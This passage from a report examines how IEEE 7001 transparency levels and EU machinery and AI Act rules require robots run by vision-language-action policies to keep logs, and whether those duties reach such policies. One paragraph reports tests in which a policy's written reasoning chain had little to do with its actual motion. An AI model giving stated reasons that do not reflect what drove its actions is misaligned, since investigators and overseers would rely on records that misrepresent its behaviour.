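The engineering association IEEE took a broader approach with a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including accident investigators. For investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the situation around the robot. Level 2 adds a timestamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 3 adds high-level decisions and a standard log format, level 4 adds the reasons for those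 decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. IEEE published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022).

Level 4 is difficult to apply to a VLA. A policy that writes a reasoning chain could log the chain as its reason, and the log would look complete. But the tests on DeepThinkVLA showed that such text may have little to do with the motion. The drafters raised the general problem when they asked whether a neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand what the parts do together.

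A robot with a manual and no recorder would also comply with the draft, because a system needs to reach level 1 for only one group, and level 1 for users is a manual. The draft describes the recorder's requirements only in general terms, so even a robot at level 3 might not save the noise or the full chunk.

### Recording duties in EU law

These standards are voluntary, but the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes some records compulsory. Manufacturers must comply with it from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

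The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports. It moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of regulated products. As a result, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules. The omnibus did not change the machinery regulation's existing recording duties.

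| Rule | What it covers | What to keep | How long | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1, first list, (f) | Control systems of machinery generally | Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine reaches the market or enters service | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1, second list, (b) | Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying autonomy | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
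| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI systems outside machinery and certain other products | Automatic logs of events | At least six months, unless other law sets a different period | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Requirements the Commission has to add for machinery | High-risk AI systems in machinery | Must reflect the AI Act's duties, including its logging rules | The omnibus sets no period | By 2 August 2028 |

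Both machinery records exist only to prove to a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. These provisions give an injured person or an independent auditor no right to see the records. The regulation also excludes machinery built for temporary research use in laboratories and most road vehicles, so it doesn't cover the driving policies described earlier.

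### Whether the duty reaches a VLA

Suppose a VLA chooses and carries out the motions of a robot arm in a canteen kitchen, and a separate program slows the arm when somebody's hand comes close. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk. The separate program clearly has such a function, so the one-year duty to record safety-related decisions would cover it, provided the arm counts as self-evolving. The VLA's job is to move soup, so the duty probably doesn't cover its choice if it grasps the ketchup or takes a path that knocks over the milk.

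The omnibus supports this reading, though it addresses the AI Act's definition, not the machinery regulation's. Its introductory text excludes systems intended only for automation, convenience or better performance, and adds that being built into a regulated product doesn't give a system a safety function. Whether a system has one depends on the provider's intended purpose. If the manufacturer had left out the separate program and relied on the VLA to keep away from people's hands, the VLA would be carrying out a protective measure, and the duty should apply to it.

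It is also unclear which policies count as "self-evolving", because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include the term. A policy that keeps learning in the kitchen easily fits, but one whose weights stay fixed after training may not. The requirements due by August 2028 could cover more policies, because they also apply to high-risk AI systems that are themselves products under the regulation. It is also an open question whether a policy sold inside a robot arm is a product of its own.

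Section 1.1.9 of the same annex may cover updates to the VLA, because it requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software, including software unrelated to safety. This should produce a record when someone installs a new checkpoint. But the section sets no retention period, and a policy running on a remote server may not count as installed on the machine.

Where the one-year duty does apply, the regulation doesn't list the data to save. "Hand detected at 28 cm, arm slowed" might be a good account of a simple program's decision. For a VLA with a safety function, a manufacturer might save the images and the executed commands, which would show what the arm did near the hand. But without the noise and the full chunk, nobody could recompute the inference exactly or test what caused it. Recomputing it also requires the weights. The five-year log has to trace which versions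 of the safety software the manufacturer uploaded, but the provision doesn't expressly require the manufacturer to keep a working copy of each one. If the manufacturer deletes an old checkpoint after an update, the investigator may have a year of inputs but no way to run them through the network that was in use.
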